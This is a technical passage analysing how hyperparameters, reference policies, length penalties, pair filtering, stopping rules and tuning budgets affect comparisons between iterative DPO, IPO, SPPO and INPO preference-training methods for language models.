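| DPO, β = 0.03 (Lin and colleagues) | 37 |
| INPO, η = 0.005 | 50 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 110 |
| SPPO, η = 1,000, two answers and a certain winner | 500 |

The recipe behind INPO's baseline has the earliest cutoff in this table. Lin and colleagues, who did search for good DPO settings, chose a β less than a third of that recipe's, but they used a different model and tuned for accuracy at ranking answers.

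The learning rate interacts with β. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes little. β therefore mainly affects when the gradient from a preference pair fades, while the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy can move before training ends. If the learning rate is very low, the run ends before any pair reaches that point, and all small values of β give similar results. Someone who searches over β only at that learning rate can wrongly conclude that β doesn't matter.

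Dong and colleagues used a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and Lin and colleagues used $10^{-6}$, both for two epochs. The grid search by Lin and colleagues is the most direct evidence here of how much these settings matter, but it measured ranking accuracy, not win rates. The effect on win rates could be larger, because errors in one round change the data for the next.

### Fixed and updated reference policies

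Dong and colleagues started each round from the latest policy but kept the original fine-tuned model as the DPO reference. This halved the training time compared with restarting from the original model every round, and they saw no loss in performance.

A fixed reference limits how far the policy moves over the whole run. Suppose one answer wins 90% of its labeled comparisons with another. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-probability gap between the two answers is $\ln(9)/0.1$, or about 22, larger under the policy than under the reference. If the reference never changes, the target stays the same in every round. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the gap can grow by about 22 each round, for a total of about 66 after three rounds.

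At its chosen step size, INPO's target gap on the same pair is 80 in the first round. With its blended reference, the total target after three rounds is about 169, almost eight times that of DPO with a fixed reference. Real runs train on the best and worst of several answers and may stop far short of these targets, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how differently the two methods were set up.

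There is some evidence that a more recent reference helps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* cites work from 2024 in which DPO with periodic sampling could outperform fully on-policy DPO when the reference was updated more often. Wang and colleagues got clearly worse results when they held MPO's reference fixed. But Zhang and colleagues gained one or two points on AlpacaEval by blending the original policy back into the reference. An intermediate setting may be best for DPO too, but neither the SPPO nor the INPO experiments include a DPO run with a blended reference.

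### Adding a likelihood term

As Wu and colleagues point out, Pal and colleagues observed in 2024 that DPO can make the losing answer less likely while barely changing the winning one. A developer can counter this by rewarding the winner's probability directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

At the first training step, the DPO loss has a gradient of magnitude $\beta/2$ with respect to each log-probability, or 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ would double the winner's gradient and leave the loser's unchanged. The added gradient doesn't shrink as the gap between winner and loser grows, so a large $\alpha$ turns the method into ordinary imitation of the best sampled answer.

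This addresses the same weakness as the extra term in SPPO's loss. Dong and colleagues describe several 2024 methods that add such a term to iterative DPO to encourage exploration, and their public code includes it as an option. Wu and colleagues used the plain DPO loss for their baseline, so their experiments can't show whether SPPO does better than DPO with this one-line change.

### Length penalties

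A ranker's slight bias toward long answers can have a large effect, because the loop selects the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. Dong and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. It averaged 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an older reward model, and 0.06 for their own.

If the relationship is linear, the expected difference in length between the best and worst of eight answers is the correlation times 2.85 standard deviations. If the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 600 characters, the preferred answer is on average about 320 characters longer with UltraRM-13B and about 100 longer with the other model. Training on this difference makes the policy's answers longer, and the next round repeats the same selection.

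Even with the less biased reward model, answers became much longer than those of the starting model. Dong and colleagues therefore tested a penalty on length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. Setting $\lambda$ to the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, reward over length, removes the linear part of the bias. They considered such a penalty easier to apply to a reward model than to a preference model. It is possible with both, though, since one can subtract $\lambda(|y|-|y'|)$ from the relative score that PairRM gives a pair before converting it to a probability.

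A penalty of this kind would be an obvious improvement to Snorkel's recipe, which lengthened answers by 63%. SPPO might benefit less, because its answers grew by only 29%, so the 2.14-point gap between them might shrink further if both used the penalty.

### Filtering the training pairs

Dong and colleagues dropped pairs in which the best and worst answers were identical. A stricter filter can help much more. When Xiao and colleagues kept only the easiest 30% of prompts, one round of DPO scored 2.9 points higher on AlpacaEval than three rounds of SPPO starting from the same Mistral model, and was almost level with it on Arena-Hard. The DPO run used a much larger ranker, and its AlpacaEval score may be slightly inflated, but DPO can clearly do much better than 22.3 from this starting point.

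Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced the training targets for pairs of similar answers, which works like a soft filter. On Llama-3-8B, this change alone raised SPPO's third-round AlpacaEval score from 44.8 to 46.2. A developer could do the same in iterative DPO by giving such pairs less weight. The gain is small enough to be noise, but if it is real, it comes from better handling of PairRM's mistakes, so it should not be specific to self-play.

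### Choosing when to stop

Wu and colleagues' DPO run scored highest on AlpacaEval after the second round, and its academic average fell each round, from 65.6 to 65.4 to 64.5. Their IPO run scored highest after the first round, with AlpacaEval scores of 23.8, 21.1 and 20.1. SPPO's final AlpacaEval score is 8.5 points above IPO's final score but only 4.8 above IPO's first-round score.

PairRM scored each new version of DPO, IPO and SPPO above the one before, so it would not have revealed any of this. A rule that stopped training when the PairRM win rate stopped rising would have let all three methods run to the end, even with held-out prompts. The rule needs a judge other than the ranker used in training. Dong and colleagues use a validation set to select the best policy from all rounds, and they use human judgment to choose the published model, which also guards against this problem.

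SPPO's AlpacaEval score keeps rising when only the training ranker is available, which makes it easier to use than a method that requires an outside judge to decide when to stop. This convenience disappears for a developer who already has a second judge. SPPO can also get worse with more rounds, since its average score on academic benchmarks peaked in the second.

### Tuning budgets and the best of several trials

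Zhang and colleagues tried five values of η for INPO, ran SPPO from its official code and took the DPO settings from Dong and colleagues' published recipe. Dong and colleagues had already done some tuning, but they developed the recipe with a reward model and their own fine-tuned starting model. Zhang and colleagues also used it with a preference model and with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, where other settings might have worked better.

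Wu and colleagues were more even-handed, selecting settings for SPPO, DPO and IPO by the same measure, PairRM win rate, but they may still have searched more thoroughly for some methods than for others.

Reporting the best of several trials inflates a score even when every setting is equally good. Suppose five settings of one method score 27.2, 28.8, 27.6, 29.2 and 27.2, and the differences are pure luck. The average is 28.0, but the experimenter reports 29.2. A single run of an equally good baseline scores 28.0 on average, so the tuned method appears to lead by 1.2 points. Rerunning the winning setting with a new seed would give 28.0 on average.

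In practice, some settings are better than others. If true quality varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 point, observed scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}$, or about 2.2 points. The best of five settings then appears 2.6 points above the average setting. Four fifths of that, or 2.1 points, is real improvement, and the other 0.5 points is luck.

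So the larger danger in unequal tuning is that the baseline misses the real improvement it would get from tuning. Rerunning with new seeds would show that half a point was luck, but the other 2.1 points would remain, and a reader could easily credit them to the algorithm. The only way to remove them is to search equally for the baseline's best settings. For INPO, that would have meant training four more DPO settings for three rounds each.

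Selecting by a measure other than the one reported reduces the part of the score due to luck. If the errors in PairRM win rates and AlpacaEval scores have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of five by PairRM inflates the AlpacaEval score half as much as choosing by AlpacaEval itself. This works in favor of the SPPO comparison, regardless of the number of trials.

### How much repeated runs differ

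Wu et al. and Zhang et al. each report one score per method and setting, so their tables don't show how much a new seed would change the result. Across three repeated DPO runs by Xiao et al., scores had standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.3 points.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives another rough estimate. They trained their version of SPPO on Llama-3-8B three times, each time with a different small model for measuring the similarity between answers. The AlpacaEval scores were:

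| Similarity model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 36.8 | 44.1 | 47.7 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 39.0 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 38.2 | 44.8 | 47.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The order of the three similarity models changes from round to round, which suggests that most of the variation is luck and not a real difference between them. These figures agree well with those from Xiao and colleagues. Together they put the variation between runs at a third of a point to a little over one point.

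Baselines can vary more than that. Wu and colleagues give IPO's best AlpacaEval score as 25.45 in their text, but the highest score in their table is 23.78. The first number may come from an earlier set of runs. If so, a change in settings or seed moved the baseline by 1.7 points.

With $m$ runs of each method, a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and a paired evaluation error of $e$, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

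$$\sqrt{e^2 + \frac{2s^2}{m}}$$

If $e$ and $s$ are both 1 point, the standard error is 1.7 points with one run of each method and 1.3 points with three. It would take about 14 runs of each method for SPPO's 2.14-point lead over Snorkel's model to be twice its standard error. At the speed Chen and colleagues report for SPPO on Llama-3-8B, those 28 three-round runs would take about four days on eight H100 processors.
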